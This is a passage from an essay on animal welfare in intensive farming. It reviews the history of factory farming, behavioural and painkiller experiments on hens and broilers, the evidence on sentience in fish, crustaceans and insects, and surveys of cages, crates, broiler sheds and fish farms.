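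Private competition can't be the whole explanation, because communist countries adopted many of the same methods. From the late 1950s, Soviet-bloc governments built factories to make antibiotic feed supplements. According to Kirchhelle, planners wanted people to eat more meat and farm workers to move into other jobs. The planners had no American-style contracts to enforce, but they too wanted more meat from less labour and feed. This supports a broad version of premise 2, in which "cost" means the resources an animal uses, whoever pays for them.

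### What the old limits had done for the animals

Little in this history suggests that anyone wanted animals to suffer. In the 1930s, advocates of indoor piggeries claimed that pigs would be healthier and more comfortable there because they would be sheltered from bad weather and free of worms. Some inventions did help the animals. Vitamin D prevented lameness, and testing saved a great many chicks from pullorum.

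But the same inventions also reduced what a farmer had to provide. Before the 1920s, a farmer who wanted healthy hens had to let them out in the sun, which also gave them fresh air, exercise and ground to scratch in, whether or not the farmer cared about those things. Once cod-liver oil supplied vitamin D, the only reason left to let hens out was that they might like it, and a farmer competing on price could not easily afford to act on that. Similarly, iron supplements meant that piglets no longer needed access to soil, and disease control meant that animals no longer needed as much space. Each technique removed a biological limit that had forced farmers to take some care of their animals. Those limits had only ever protected animals from harms that reduced output, so they did not protect a hen that was bored or frustrated but still laid well.

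The cheapest way of keeping an animal isn't always bad for it. Roadnight's paddocks, one British response to virus pneumonia, were cheap, and the pigs on them were remarkably healthy. Another response came from Jimmy Jordan, who kept 4,000 pigs in County Down. He noticed that the disease did less damage in summer and in houses fouled with dung and urine, so he lowered a roof and sealed the door and windows. In these "sweat boxes", the air was very hot and almost saturated with moisture, and the walls were slimy. Farmers packed in up to four times as many pigs as in other indoor systems and didn't clean between batches. Few conventional farms were as productive. Government researchers in Northern Ireland suggested that the damp air made infected particles swell, so that the pigs' tonsils filtered them out. They also warned against judging the sweat box by human preferences instead of the pigs'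 own comfort and wellbeing. That warning is fair, but good growth figures don't show what the pigs preferred.

### *Animal Machines* and the Brambell report

Most of the British public knew little about these methods until 1964, when the campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, which described battery cages, veal crates, sweat boxes and the routine trimming of beaks and tails. The book became a bestseller, and Kirchhelle's biography of Harrison credits it with popularising the term "factory farming". Indoor systems were well established by then, and consumers had been buying more and more of their products without knowing how farmers produced them. The growth in sales up to that point is therefore poor evidence that people had considered the animals' conditions and accepted them.

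The reaction was so strong that the government appointed a committee to investigate. The zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell chaired it, and its members included W. H. Thorpe, an expert on animal behaviour from Cambridge. The committee reported in 1965 that the sweat boxes were too dark for anyone to inspect the pigs and spot the sick ones. The pigs had hardly any space, had to spend time lying down to avoid overheating, and quickly became covered in excrement.

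The report also proposed that farm animals should have at least enough room to turn round, groom themselves, get up, lie down and stretch their limbs without difficulty. Neither gestation crates nor battery cages meet this minimum, and a hen in a battery cage can't fully stretch her wings. Legal bans on either came only decades later. Meanwhile, farmers who had invested in specialised buildings were reluctant to write them off, and a 1967 estimate put the time for a new pig house to pay for itself at ten years.

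## Experiments on what confined animals feel and want

Neither growth figures nor a visitor's disgust at the slimy walls could show whether pigs were comfortable in a sweat box. Animals can't report their feelings, so researchers infer them from where an animal goes, how hard it will work to get there, and whether it seeks out painkillers. Animals have evolved to seek situations that help them survive and breed and to avoid those that harm them. Humans tend to find the first kind pleasant and the second unpleasant, so if a hen has feelings at all, the things she works to reach probably feel good to her. In *Assessing animal welfare*, Paul, Browne and colleagues think that such tests offer the most direct insight researchers can get into how animals feel.

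Most of the experiments below use chickens, which suits the argument because most farmed land animals are chickens.

### Choice tests

The simplest experiment lets an animal choose between two places. Paul and colleagues housed 60 commercial laying hens in groups of five. They gave half the hens a pen with features most hens had preferred in earlier experiments: deep wood shavings, a dustbath, high perches, a padded nest box and treats such as sweetcorn and chopped cheese. The other hens had half the space, a wire floor, one low perch, four hours of white noise a day and regular frights, such as an inflatable toy lowered into the pen on a string. Months later, each hen made seven choices in a T-shaped maze between a pen like her own and the middling pen where she had started.

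Hens in the better pens scratched and pecked at the ground more and had a slower pulse when somebody handled them. The same was true of hens who preferred their own pen, whichever kind it was. The difference in scratching is weaker evidence than the difference in pulse, because a wire floor offers little to scratch at.

Hens differ in what they want. In earlier work by the same group, individual hens chose consistently over long periods, but some kept choosing what most others avoided. Upbringing can explain part of this. Early experience with a food's colour or flavour can determine what chickens prefer later, and a hen raised in a cage may similarly avoid a field because it is unfamiliar. A single choice by a cage-reared hen is therefore poor evidence that she likes cages. Hens also sometimes visit the worse of two places to check whether it has changed, which is one reason to test each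 bird several times.

A choice test can only rank the options. A hen who prefers shavings to wire might be content or miserable on both. A ranking alone therefore can't support premise 3, that many farmed animals have bad lives. We also need to know how strongly animals want what they lack, and whether they suffer without it.

### Demand tests

To measure how strongly an animal wants something, researchers make the animal work for it. They may put a weighted door in its way and add weight until the animal gives up. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* describes food as the gold standard of comparison, since every animal needs it. The method comes from economics. The zoologist Marian Dawkins applied consumer demand theory to caged hens in a 1983 paper called "Battery hens name their price".

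One common measure is the elasticity of demand:

elasticity = −(% change in number of visits) ÷ (% change in door weight)

If the door gets 20% heavier and a hen makes 10% fewer visits, the elasticity of her demand is 0.5. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is below 1, meaning she cuts her visits by a smaller proportion than the weight increases. People's demand for necessities is also inelastic. Another measure is the reservation price, the weight of the heaviest door the hen will push.

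A battery cage has no nest. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained twelve hens to push against a locked door to reach a pen with an enclosed nest box. A computer opened the door once a hen had done enough work. The researchers tested each hen at 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she laid. They then shut her in the nest pen for one to four hours and measured how hard she worked to get home to food, water, litter and a perch.

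The hens worked harder for the nest as laying approached. Forty minutes before laying, they worked about as hard for it as they did to get home after four hours without food. Twenty minutes before laying, they worked harder than in any other nest test. Four hours without food is only a missed meal, so the result doesn't show that a nest matters as much as survival. But the home pen offered more than food, so if anything the comparison understates how much the hens wanted the nest. A modern hen lays almost every day, so a caged hen probably feels this want almost every day, though at full strength only for a short time.

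Olsson and Keeling (2002), in *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*, measured how hard hens would push to reach a perch. They first found the heaviest door that each of eight hens could push, then tested her once a day, when the lights went out, with doors set at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of that maximum. On some nights the door led to a perch, and on others to a sham perch that a hen couldn't roost on. The hens pushed significantly heavier doors for the real one. The sham perch is a good control because it rules out habit or curiosity as the reason for this difference. In a second experiment, another hen was behind the door, and four of the eight hens refused to go through, probably because the two birds had been fighting.

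It is hard to measure how much a hen values a perch. *The push door for measuring motivation in hens*, a companion paper on the method, points out that a hen can eat a little food and come back for more, but a perch is useful only if she can stay on it all night. Standard demand curves assume that the size of the reward makes no difference, so they don't suit all-or-nothing goods like perches.

*Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access* (Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues, 2025) tested how heavy a door nine hens would push to reach feed or the outdoors. The door weighed 150 grams at first and 100 grams more every two days. No hen pushed a 650-gram door to reach feed, but at least one pushed a 750-gram door to get outside. The heaviest door a hen would push averaged 445 grams for both, more than a quarter of a hen's body weight. Demand for the outdoors was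 less sensitive to the door's weight than demand for feed.

Three features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it. The feed test came first, so the hens had two more weeks of practice with the doors before the outdoor test. They also received 90 grams of feed every evening, enough to live and lay eggs on. All nine lived in one pen and could have copied each other. It is fair to conclude that these hens wanted to go outside about as much as they wanted extra food, but not that they wanted it as much as the food they needed.

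The outdoor area also had a net fence to keep out predators, and the researchers shut the hens indoors at night. A hen pushing on the door can't weigh the risk of foxes. Animals can want things that harm them, especially when the harm comes later or from something they have never met, so a farm that gives hens what they work for may still injure more of them.

A more basic difficulty is that wanting something isn't the same as suffering without it. Someone may queue for ice cream but not suffer if the shop is closed. In the title of a 2000 paper on dustbathing, Tina Widowski and Ian Duncan asked whether hens are "increasing pleasure rather than reducing suffering". Demand tests can't distinguish between the two, but watching animals that can't get what they want can help. Olsson and Keeling note that hens with no perch within reach show signs of unrest at night, which looks more like frustration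 than the mere absence of a treat.

### Painkillers

Pain is bad in itself, so evidence of pain bears on premise 3 more directly than evidence of a preference. An animal that seeks out a painkiller is probably in pain if the drug has no appeal except relief. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes early experiments of this kind, in which rats with arthritis chose to take an anti-inflammatory painkiller or the opioid fentanyl, while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

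Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, tested whether lame broilers would choose feed containing a painkiller. They taught lame and sound birds from commercial flocks to tell two feeds apart by colour, one of them containing the anti-inflammatory painkiller carprofen, and then let them eat from both. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet. In a preliminary study to find a suitable dose, lame birds also walked better the more carprofen they ate.

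People often cite this result as proof that lame chickens are in pain, but Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance*, report that Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2011. *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* adds that the birds in the original experiment varied in how much they ate, and that individual birds became more or less lame during it.

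Danbury's birds may also have eaten too little carprofen to relieve pain. Their feed supplied about 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas in an experiment on laying hens, it took at least 30 milligrams per kilogram, injected into muscle, to reduce signs of pain. If broilers need as much, Danbury's birds could hardly have felt any relief, and something else must explain their choice. But smaller doses seem to affect lame broilers. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, sound birds took about 11 seconds to complete an obstacle course, lame birds took about 34, and lame birds on carprofen took 18. Hothersall and colleagues give the dose in that experiment as 1 milligram per kilogram.

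Their own results were mixed. They stood birds in 4 centimetres of tepid water, which broilers mildly dislike sitting in, and timed how long each bird stayed on its feet. Lame birds given carprofen or a similar drug, meloxicam, stood for longer than lame birds given salt water, with 16 to 22 lame birds in each group. But neither drug made lame birds cross an obstacle in their pen sooner or more often. Both drugs also reduce inflammation, so a bird might stand for longer because its joints work better rather than because they hurt less. To separate the two explanations, the researchers tried butorphanol, an opioid that relieves pain without affecting inflammation. It made the birds sleepy and didn't help them stand. Pain is still the most likely reason lame broilers move badly, because many experiments support it, but the self-dosing experiment isn't enough to show this on its own.

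Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, used butorphanol in a better design. They studied 35 hens with healed keel (breastbone) fractures and 12 without fractures. Over three days, each hen spent twelve half-hour sessions in a place of one colour after an injection of either butorphanol or salt water. A day later, she began a second round with the other injection and a place of a different colour. Each hen then chose between the two places seven times, with no drug in her body.

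The hens with fractures preferred the place where they had felt the effects of butorphanol, and the hens without fractures had no preference. If the drug were simply enjoyable, both groups should have preferred that place. Injecting it also avoided the problem of uneven feed intake. The comparison group had only twelve hens, but this is good evidence that a keel fracture still hurts after it has healed.

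Negative results are harder to interpret. Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008) offered the painkiller carprofen to 80 young hens whose beaks had been trimmed at one day old, and reported in *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* that it did not relieve their pain. When a painkiller does not help an animal, the drug may not work on that kind of pain, the animal may not have taken enough of it, or there may be little pain left to relieve.

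### Judgement-bias tests

The fourth design is meant to measure mood. Unhappy people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous events, and *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* gives an evolutionary reason why animals might do the same. An animal that has recently had bad experiences has grounds to expect more, so caution makes sense when it can't tell what is going on. Researchers first showed the effect in rats.

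Paul and colleagues used the test on 24 of their 60 hens. Each hen learned to peck a screen for a mealworm when it showed an orange circle of one intensity. She also learned not to peck when the circle was much paler or much stronger, because pecking then brought a puff of air in the face. The researchers then showed her circles of intermediate shades and counted pecking as optimistic, because it suggested that she expected a mealworm.

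After six weeks in the new pens, the hens who preferred their own pen were more optimistic than those who didn't, but after 24 weeks they no longer were. The hens may have got used to their pens by then, or learned that the intermediate circles never produced a mealworm. The first result may also have been a fluke, with so few birds. The optimism scores didn't correlate with any of the other measures of welfare, and the researchers say they can't tell whether this is "evidence of absence or merely absence of evidence".

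The earlier studies of chickens they summarize had equally mixed results. Hens responded more optimistically at about 29°C, which they prefer, than at 20°C, and broiler chicks given a stress hormone responded more pessimistically. But one experiment found no difference between hens in enriched and basic pens, and another found none between hens left alone in a strange place and undisturbed hens.

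Studies of other animals provide better support. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, pooled experiments with mood-altering drugs and found that the drugs shifted the animals' judgements. Drugs that cause anxiety or depression had larger effects than drugs that treat them. One type of antidepressant made animals more pessimistic, which does not fit the theory well.

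Something other than mood may also explain how an animal responds to the intermediate shades. Training teaches it to respond strongly to some shades and weakly to others, so its responses form a curve across the range. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes that this curve can shift, which would change those responses even if the animal felt no better or worse. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues called judgement-bias tests promising in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* (2016), but *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (2026) still lists repeated testing and responses to ambiguous signals among the methodological problems. For chickens, the judgement-bias test is the least reliable of the four designs.

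### Which farmed animals are sentient

All these experiments assume that the animal feels something. A robot vacuum cleaner also seeks out its charger and avoids stairs, and nobody thinks it suffers. No behaviour can prove that an animal is conscious, so scientists look for several kinds of evidence that would be surprising if the animal weren't.

Researchers studying animal pain first distinguish it from nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage. Nociception can trigger a reflex, as when someone's hand jerks away from a hot stove before they feel anything. *Assessing the Welfare of Spiny Lobsters and True Lobsters in Aquaria* (2025) describes these reflexes as brief responses that don't depend on what else the animal wants and don't change its later behaviour. Longer-lasting or more flexible responses are better evidence of pain.

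The most influential set of criteria comes from a review that the British government commissioned from the London School of Economics in 2021. Jonathan Birch and his colleagues went through about 300 studies of decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). They asked whether these animals have:

- nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage
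- brain regions that combine information from different senses
- connections between the nociceptors and those regions
- responses to injury that painkillers or anaesthetics change
- a capacity to trade off avoiding harm against getting something else they want
- flexible ways of protecting themselves, such as tending a wound
- learning that goes beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it
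- a tendency to seek out painkillers when injured

Mammals and birds do well on these criteria. The arthritic rats sought out painkillers, and the hens with broken keels in effect did the same when they returned to the place where the drug had worked. Mammals also have brains with the same basic structure as ours, and drugs that change human moods seem to change theirs. Few scientists now dispute that mammals and birds can feel pain.

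The dispute about fish matters more for the totals, since farms kill more fish than birds and mammals combined. Bony fish have nociceptors and react to injury in ways consistent with feeling pain. Sceptics reply that conscious pain depends on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which fish lack. But birds also lack a layered neocortex, so anyone who accepts that chickens feel pain must accept that some other structure can produce it. A sceptic could still argue that birds have a close equivalent and fish don't. Maximilian Padden Elder, writing on the fish pain debate in 2014, cites evidence that deeper parts of the brain are enough and thinks the neocortex objection treats humans as the standard for every other species. The case that fish feel pain is good, though less secure than the case for chickens.

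Opinion on decapods has changed quickly. According to *Decapod Crustaceans in Animal Welfare Law* (2026), they were once thought to have only reflexes. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) recounts that as late as 2009, the UK parliament considered the evidence for their sentience inconclusive. Some of the best evidence against the reflex view comes from hermit crabs. After an electric shock, they abandon a poor shell more readily than a good one, whereas a simple reflex would not depend on the shell's quality. Birch's team rated the evidence of sentience as "strong" for most crabs and "substantial but not strong" for lobsters. Parliament then included decapods and cephalopods in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

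The evidence is still complex and incomplete, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it, according to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025). Most farmed decapods are shrimps and prawns, so findings about hermit crabs only help if the two are alike in the relevant ways. In *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)*, Campbell and Lee (2025) collected the behaviour tests run on these animals so far, hoping that such tests can guide how farms keep them, as they already do for livestock.

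The case for insects is weaker. A review of more than 350 studies found strong evidence of pain in at least two orders, one containing flies and mosquitoes and the other cockroaches and termites, but only in adults. Black soldier flies belong to the first order, but farms kill most of them as larvae. Mealworms are beetle larvae, so they belong to neither order. Shelley Adamo, who reviewed the question in 2016, considered it unsettled. Insects can learn in complex ways, but she pointed out that simpler mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, even in robots. The same objection applies in principle to hens, but they are much more closely related to us, so similar behaviour is more likely to have a similar cause. Farms may be killing trillions of insects a year by 2033, which could add anywhere from no suffering to a great deal.

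## What studies on working farms found in cages, crates and sheds

The butorphanol experiment, on 47 hens, showed that a broken keel probably goes on hurting after it has healed, but it was too small to show how many hens on farms have broken keels. Measuring that requires surveys of large numbers of animals on working farms. Such surveys are good for establishing prevalence, the share of animals with a given injury. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because farms with different housing usually also differ in breed, feed and staff skill. Counting sores also doesn't measure how much they bother the animal.

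The European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union's official adviser on food and farming, for advice while reviewing the EU's animal welfare laws, partly in response to a citizens' initiative called End the Cage Age. EFSA published opinions on pigs in 2022 and on broilers and laying hens in 2023. Its panel identified the most serious harms in each kind of housing by judging how severe, long-lasting and common each one is. In the broiler opinion, *Welfare of broilers on farm*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) assessed only harms, not anything good in the birds' lives. Such an opinion can show that farmed animals suffer serious harms, but not that their lives are worse than no life.

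### Battery cages

European law used to require at least 550 square centimetres per hen in a battery cage, which is less than the area of a sheet of A4 paper. A hen in such a cage has no nest, no perch, no room to open her wings, and nothing loose to scratch or dustbathe in. Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso (2021) note in *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* that the overwhelming majority of the world's laying hens still live in cages like these.

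Furnished cages, which replaced battery cages in the EU, have a nest, a perch, some litter and at least 750 square centimetres per hen. *Welfare of laying hens on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) recommends keeping hens out of cages, with no more than four per square metre, which gives each hen at least 2,500 square centimetres. This density is meant to reduce feather damage and leave room for everything a hen is strongly motivated to do, including flapping her wings.

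Caged hens have weak bones because they can't fly or jump, and laying makes this worse by drawing calcium out of the skeleton for eggshells. *Understanding the Causes of Keel Bone Damage* cites a report that osteoporosis causes 20 to 35% of deaths in battery cages. If about 4% of caged hens die before 60 weeks of age, roughly one hen in a hundred dies of osteoporosis by then. Many more presumably live with brittle bones.

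Hens in every kind of housing also lose feathers, partly because other hens peck them out. A hen that roams a barn can attack many more birds than a caged hen, who can reach only the few around her. Most farmers respond by trimming beaks. Of the flocks whose beak status Schuck-Paim and colleagues knew, 84% had trimmed beaks, and about half of the flocks with intact beaks were in Norway, which banned trimming in 1974. Trimming reduces the damage from pecking but is painful. EFSA's panel thinks farmers could do without it if they managed their flocks well and gave the hens other things to peck.

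### Broken keels in and out of cages

Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen (2021), in *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens*, dissected about 120 birds from each of 40 flocks at the end of the laying period. Of the 4,756 hens, 86% had at least one broken keel. The results for the three kinds of commercial housing were:

| Housing | Hens with a fracture | Hens with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Furnished cages | 81% | 20% |
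| Barns and aviaries | 90% | 49% |
| Organic and free range | 88% | 43% |

The differences in the share of hens with any fracture could be due to chance, because flocks in the same kind of housing varied so much. But hens outside cages clearly had more fractures each. None of these hens lived in battery cages, which were no longer legal in Denmark. The nearest figures for battery cages come from a survey in Ontario of nine farms that used them and eight with floor housing. *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens* reports that the survey found fractures in 46% of hens at 50 weeks across both kinds of farm.

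Earlier surveys found a much larger advantage for cages. In one survey of 67 British flocks, 36% of hens in furnished cages had fractures, compared with 86% in free-range houses with high perches. Thøfner and colleagues suspect that the surveys missed many fractures in caged birds. Researchers usually check for fractures by feeling the keel through the skin, which works best when a large lump of new bone has formed around the break. In the Danish flocks, 59% of caged hens had only minimal lumps, compared with 15% of barn hens. Nearly all the fractures were at the rear tip of the keel, and EFSA's panel cites a study in which experienced assessors detected only 37% of fractures there.

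The panel also suggests that newer cage-free houses may have become safer because of ramps and better layouts. Both explanations could be partly right. Abdallah, Kursun and Baylan (2025) still conclude in *Keel Bone Damage in Commercial Laying Hen Hybrids* that keel damage is more common outside cages, especially in aviaries with several tiers.

Ramps reduce keel fractures, which suggests that falls and crashes cause some of them. In one study of cage-free hens, 9 to 20% of flights involved a crash. But most caged hens have fractures too, even though they can hardly fly. *Pathological characterization of keel bone fractures in laying hens* argues against external blows as the underlying cause, because the broken keels lacked the inflammatory cells that normally gather after an injury.

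Egg laying may cause the fractures instead. The tip of the keel doesn't finish hardening until a hen is 35 to 40 weeks old, months after she starts laying. In the Danish flocks, hens that started laying a week later had about 12% fewer fractures, and none of the 38 cockerels had any. But 38 birds from three breeding flocks is a small sample, and flocks that start laying late may differ in other ways. If egg laying does cause the fractures, better housing can solve only part of the problem.

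### Do more hens die outside cages?

Critics of cage-free farming often point to its death rates. In *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels*, Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016) combined data on 3,851 flocks and found higher mortality in loose housing than in cages. Free-range flocks lost 10% of their hens on average by 60 to 80 weeks of age, but individual flocks' losses ranged from nothing to 69%. Flocks with intact beaks also lost more hens. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the difference between housing systems was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for beak trimming.

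They suspected that earlier comparisons were also unfair because farmers had decades of practice with cages and very little with the alternatives. They collected data from 2000 onwards on 6,040 flocks in 16 countries, 176 million hens in all, and estimated how many hens in each flock had died by 60 weeks of age. They left out free-range flocks as far as they could.

Hen mortality showed no trend over time in battery cages, but it fell by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year in aviaries, which are cage-free houses where hens move between the floor and raised areas. In the most recent data, average mortality was between 3 and 5% in every system, with no significant differences. Long-running surveys in France and the Netherlands each found the same pattern within one country. In Norwegian free-range aviaries, mortality fell from 10.3% in 2003 to 3.3% in 2010.

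Growing experience is a plausible explanation, but the analysis tracked calendar years, not how long each farmer had used the system. Better vaccines or breeds could also have reduced deaths over the same period, though they should have helped caged hens too, unless mortality in cages was already about as low as it could go. The trend for multi-tier aviaries was less certain because it was not significant under a second statistical model. The data came mostly from Europe and North America and included none from China, India, Brazil or Mexico. Workers may also overlook more dead birds in a large open house than in a row of cages.

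Equal mortality doesn't mean equal welfare, because "what makes animals suffer is not necessarily what kills them", as Schuck-Paim and colleagues write. A sick hen in a cage may live longer because she can reach food and water without walking, but this may only prolong her illness.

The comparison matters for premise 3 because it separates harms that farmers can reduce with practice, such as deaths and some injuries, from harms caused by the cage itself, such as the lack of room for a hen to flap her wings. A hen kept without a cage has that room, but she has about a nine in ten chance of a broken keel by the end of her life. So the case that laying hens have bad lives doesn't depend entirely on battery cages.

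EFSA's advice was supposed to lead to new laws. EFSA's *Alternatives to cages recommended to improve broiler and hen welfare* gave the second half of 2023 as the expected date for the Commission's proposal. In December 2023 the Commission proposed new rules on transporting animals and on breeding dogs and cats, but none on cages.

### Gestation crates

A gestation crate measures about 0.6 by 2 metres, and a sow in one can't walk or fully extend her legs. *Global and Brazilian Scenario of Guidelines and Legislation on Welfare* describes the traditional system, in which a sow spends her pregnancy in this crate, moves to a farrowing crate to give birth and nurse her piglets, and then returns to the first crate for insemination. An average sow goes through this cycle five or six times. The EU now limits gestation crates to the first four weeks of pregnancy, but *A systematic review of the impact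 of housing on sow welfare* reports that most pregnant sows in the United States still live in individual stalls.

Sows in crates hardly move for months, and they get pressure sores, ulcers and abrasions. *Productivity of mother pigs is lower, and mortality greater* reports that their hearts and immune systems work less well, and *Management factors affecting gestating sows' welfare in group housing systems* reports that they lose muscle and bone strength.

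Many of these sows also repeatedly bite the bars or chew with nothing in their mouths. Such repetitive behaviour with no apparent purpose is called stereotypy. Researchers usually take it as a sign of poor welfare, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong. Farmers feed pregnant sows much less than they want, so that they don't get too fat, and a crate gives a hungry sow nothing to root in. Hunger may therefore explain as much of the bar-biting as confinement does. It is also hard to tell how a sow feels while doing it, since a habit can outlast the distress that started it and may even be soothing.

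Sows that don't know each other fight when farmers group them, and the dominant ones may take more than their share of the food. Crates stop sows from attacking each other and let each sow eat her own ration. *Welfare of pigs on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022), EFSA's opinion on pigs, concludes that farmers can reduce the stress of grouping at any stage of pregnancy, for instance with special mixing pens and better feeding arrangements. It also concludes that farmers can make a crated sow more comfortable by giving her bedding, but can let her move about and explore only by taking her out of the crate.

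Groups of sows are more peaceful when they have more space. *Varied residential options for gestating sows ensured welfare and productivity* (2025) cites a herd where sows in groups of 40 on deep straw did better than sows in pens of eight to ten. The larger groups had more space per sow (3.9 square metres, compared with 2.5 to 3.1) and more space in total, so a low-ranking sow could get well away from a dominant one. Because this was only one herd, we can't tell how much the straw contributed.

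The farrowing crate is harder to argue against because it stops the sow from crushing her piglets. EFSA's panel estimated that a pen needs 6.6 square metres to keep piglet deaths down, more than five times the area of a gestation crate. Smaller pens increase deaths, but larger ones don't reduce them further. Confining the sow for about a week after the birth and then opening the crate would save as many piglets as permanent crating, though the length of confinement is a rough estimate, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 16 days. The panel also expects an average farm to need at least six months to adapt to pens, which suggests that early results from new pens, like those from new aviaries, will make them look worse than they are.

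*Productivity of mother pigs is lower, and mortality greater* reports that sows do worse in countries that still use gestation crates. This is evidence against the idea that sows need crates to survive. It is only weak evidence that crates kill sows, because those countries differ from the others in many ways besides housing.

### Broiler sheds

A broiler can, in principle, walk around. What she lacks depends on how many other birds are in the shed, how well the fans work and how dry the floor is. Farmers measure stocking density in kilograms of chicken per square metre because the birds grow so much between arrival and slaughter. At 38 kilograms per square metre, a square metre holds about 15 birds of 2.5 kilograms. That gives each bird about 660 square centimetres, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper, though the birds can share the space.

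Broiler chickens' droppings build up in the litter, the bedding on the floor. Wet litter and the ammonia it gives off can burn the skin of the feet and hocks, the joints a chicken rests on when she sits. Thousands of large birds also warm the shed, and fast-growing ones cope badly with heat. Nielsen and colleagues list heat stress among the most serious harms for broilers, along with poor rest, skin damage, lack of movement and lameness, much of which comes from breeding for rapid growth.

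Crowding seems the obvious thing to blame for all this. Dawkins, Donnelly and Jones (2004), in *Chicken welfare is influenced more by housing conditions than by stocking density*, tested that idea in an experiment with 2.7 million birds. Ten large British producers each provided two sheds for each of five target densities. The researchers assigned densities to sheds at random, and the companies otherwise ran the sheds as usual. Density affected three of the outcomes:

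| Target density (kg/m²) | Birds with the best gait | Jostles per minute | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80.8% | 0.32 | 50.3 g |
| 34 | 74.2% | 0.43 | 49.9 g |
| 38 | 76.1% | 0.46 | 49.7 g |
| 42 | 68.0% | 0.57 | 48.8 g |
| 46 | 61.1% | 0.62 | 47.7 g |

It had no detectable effect on deaths, culling, leg deformities or burns, but the companies differed significantly on almost everything the researchers measured. On average 4.1% of the birds died, ranging from 1.4% in the best shed to 14.7% in the worst. Severe hock burns affected 1.5% of birds on average, but nearly half of those examined in the worst shed.

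The most likely reason was that companies differed in how well they controlled the air and litter. Sheds with wetter litter and more ammonia had more birds with damaged hocks and dirty feet, and higher levels of a stress hormone in the droppings. Litter moisture depended on factors such as the number of drinkers and the position of the heaters, and ammonia on the season and the type of ventilation. In winter, when farmers ventilate less to save heat, 5.3% of birds died, compared with 4.2% in summer, and the level of stress hormone was four times as high.

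These results undermine the claim that a little more space would make broilers much better off. A law that cut density from 42 to 34 kilograms per square metre but ignored ventilation might achieve very little. However, the paper's title is easy to misread. The researchers assigned density at random, so they could be fairly confident that it caused the differences in gait. They did not assign ventilation or litter at random, and companies with dry litter may also have had better staff or healthier chicks. The individual correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and sheds with more ammonia unexpectedly had fewer deaths. Density also had a small effect on litter moisture, so crowding may have caused some of the harm attributed to wet litter.

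The British experiment also compared crowded sheds only with other crowded sheds, so it doesn't show whether chickens would benefit from much more room. EFSA's panel recommends a maximum of 11 kilograms per square metre, little more than a third of the lowest density Dawkins and colleagues tested. The panel based this figure on experts' estimates of when foot sores increase and walking declines, and on a model of the space birds need to behave normally. It put the certainty of the figure at only 66 to 100%.

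Other trials also give mixed results within the usual commercial range. *Growth performance, behavior, gene expression, carcass characteristics, stress indicators, and economical parameters* (2025) reports that welfare starts to decline at about 34 to 38 kilograms per square metre. But *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare* (2020) found few differences between two densities within the same breed. Some broilers are kept at much higher densities. *The Impacts of Colony Cages on the Welfare of Chickens* describes a survey of 66 Chinese flocks in which those caged at more than 50 kilograms per square metre had worse welfare than those on raised net floors.

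The differences between companies complicate premise 2, that animals' living conditions depend mainly on cost. All ten companies sold chicken in much the same market, yet their birds fared very differently. Cost may explain why none of them normally kept chickens at 11 kilograms per square metre, but within the range that cost allows, the birds' welfare depends a lot on how competently people run the shed.

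### Farmed fish

Farmed fish outnumber farmed land animals, but we know much less about their conditions. Farmers keep them in ponds, tanks and net cages, and the species differ so much that no single description fits. Water quality affects fish as air and litter quality affect broilers. Crowded fish use up oxygen and foul the water with ammonia, so a tank with a strong flow can safely hold more fish than a stagnant pond. More room isn't always better, since Arctic charr, relatives of trout, tend to fight when they are few and swim in a calm shoal when they are many.

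Salmon in sea cages suffer from sea lice, parasites that eat their skin and spread easily among the many fish kept together. Some treatments, such as warm-water baths, can also injure or kill the fish.

Fish farms can lose 30 to 50% of their tilapia in the final stage of rearing, around ten times the share of hens that die by 60 weeks in recent surveys. These fish had already survived to the last stage before harvest, so the high early mortality of wild fish, which produce huge numbers of young, doesn't explain their deaths. Disease and lack of oxygen are common causes of death on fish farms, and both are probably unpleasant if fish can feel.

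## Fast-growing chickens: breeding records and comparisons of strains

Dry litter and good ventilation make a shed healthier, but they barely change how fast a broiler grows, which depends mostly on its genes. For most of history, nobody bred chickens mainly for meat. Siegel (2023) notes in *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* that chicken meat was a by-product of the egg industry until about a century ago.

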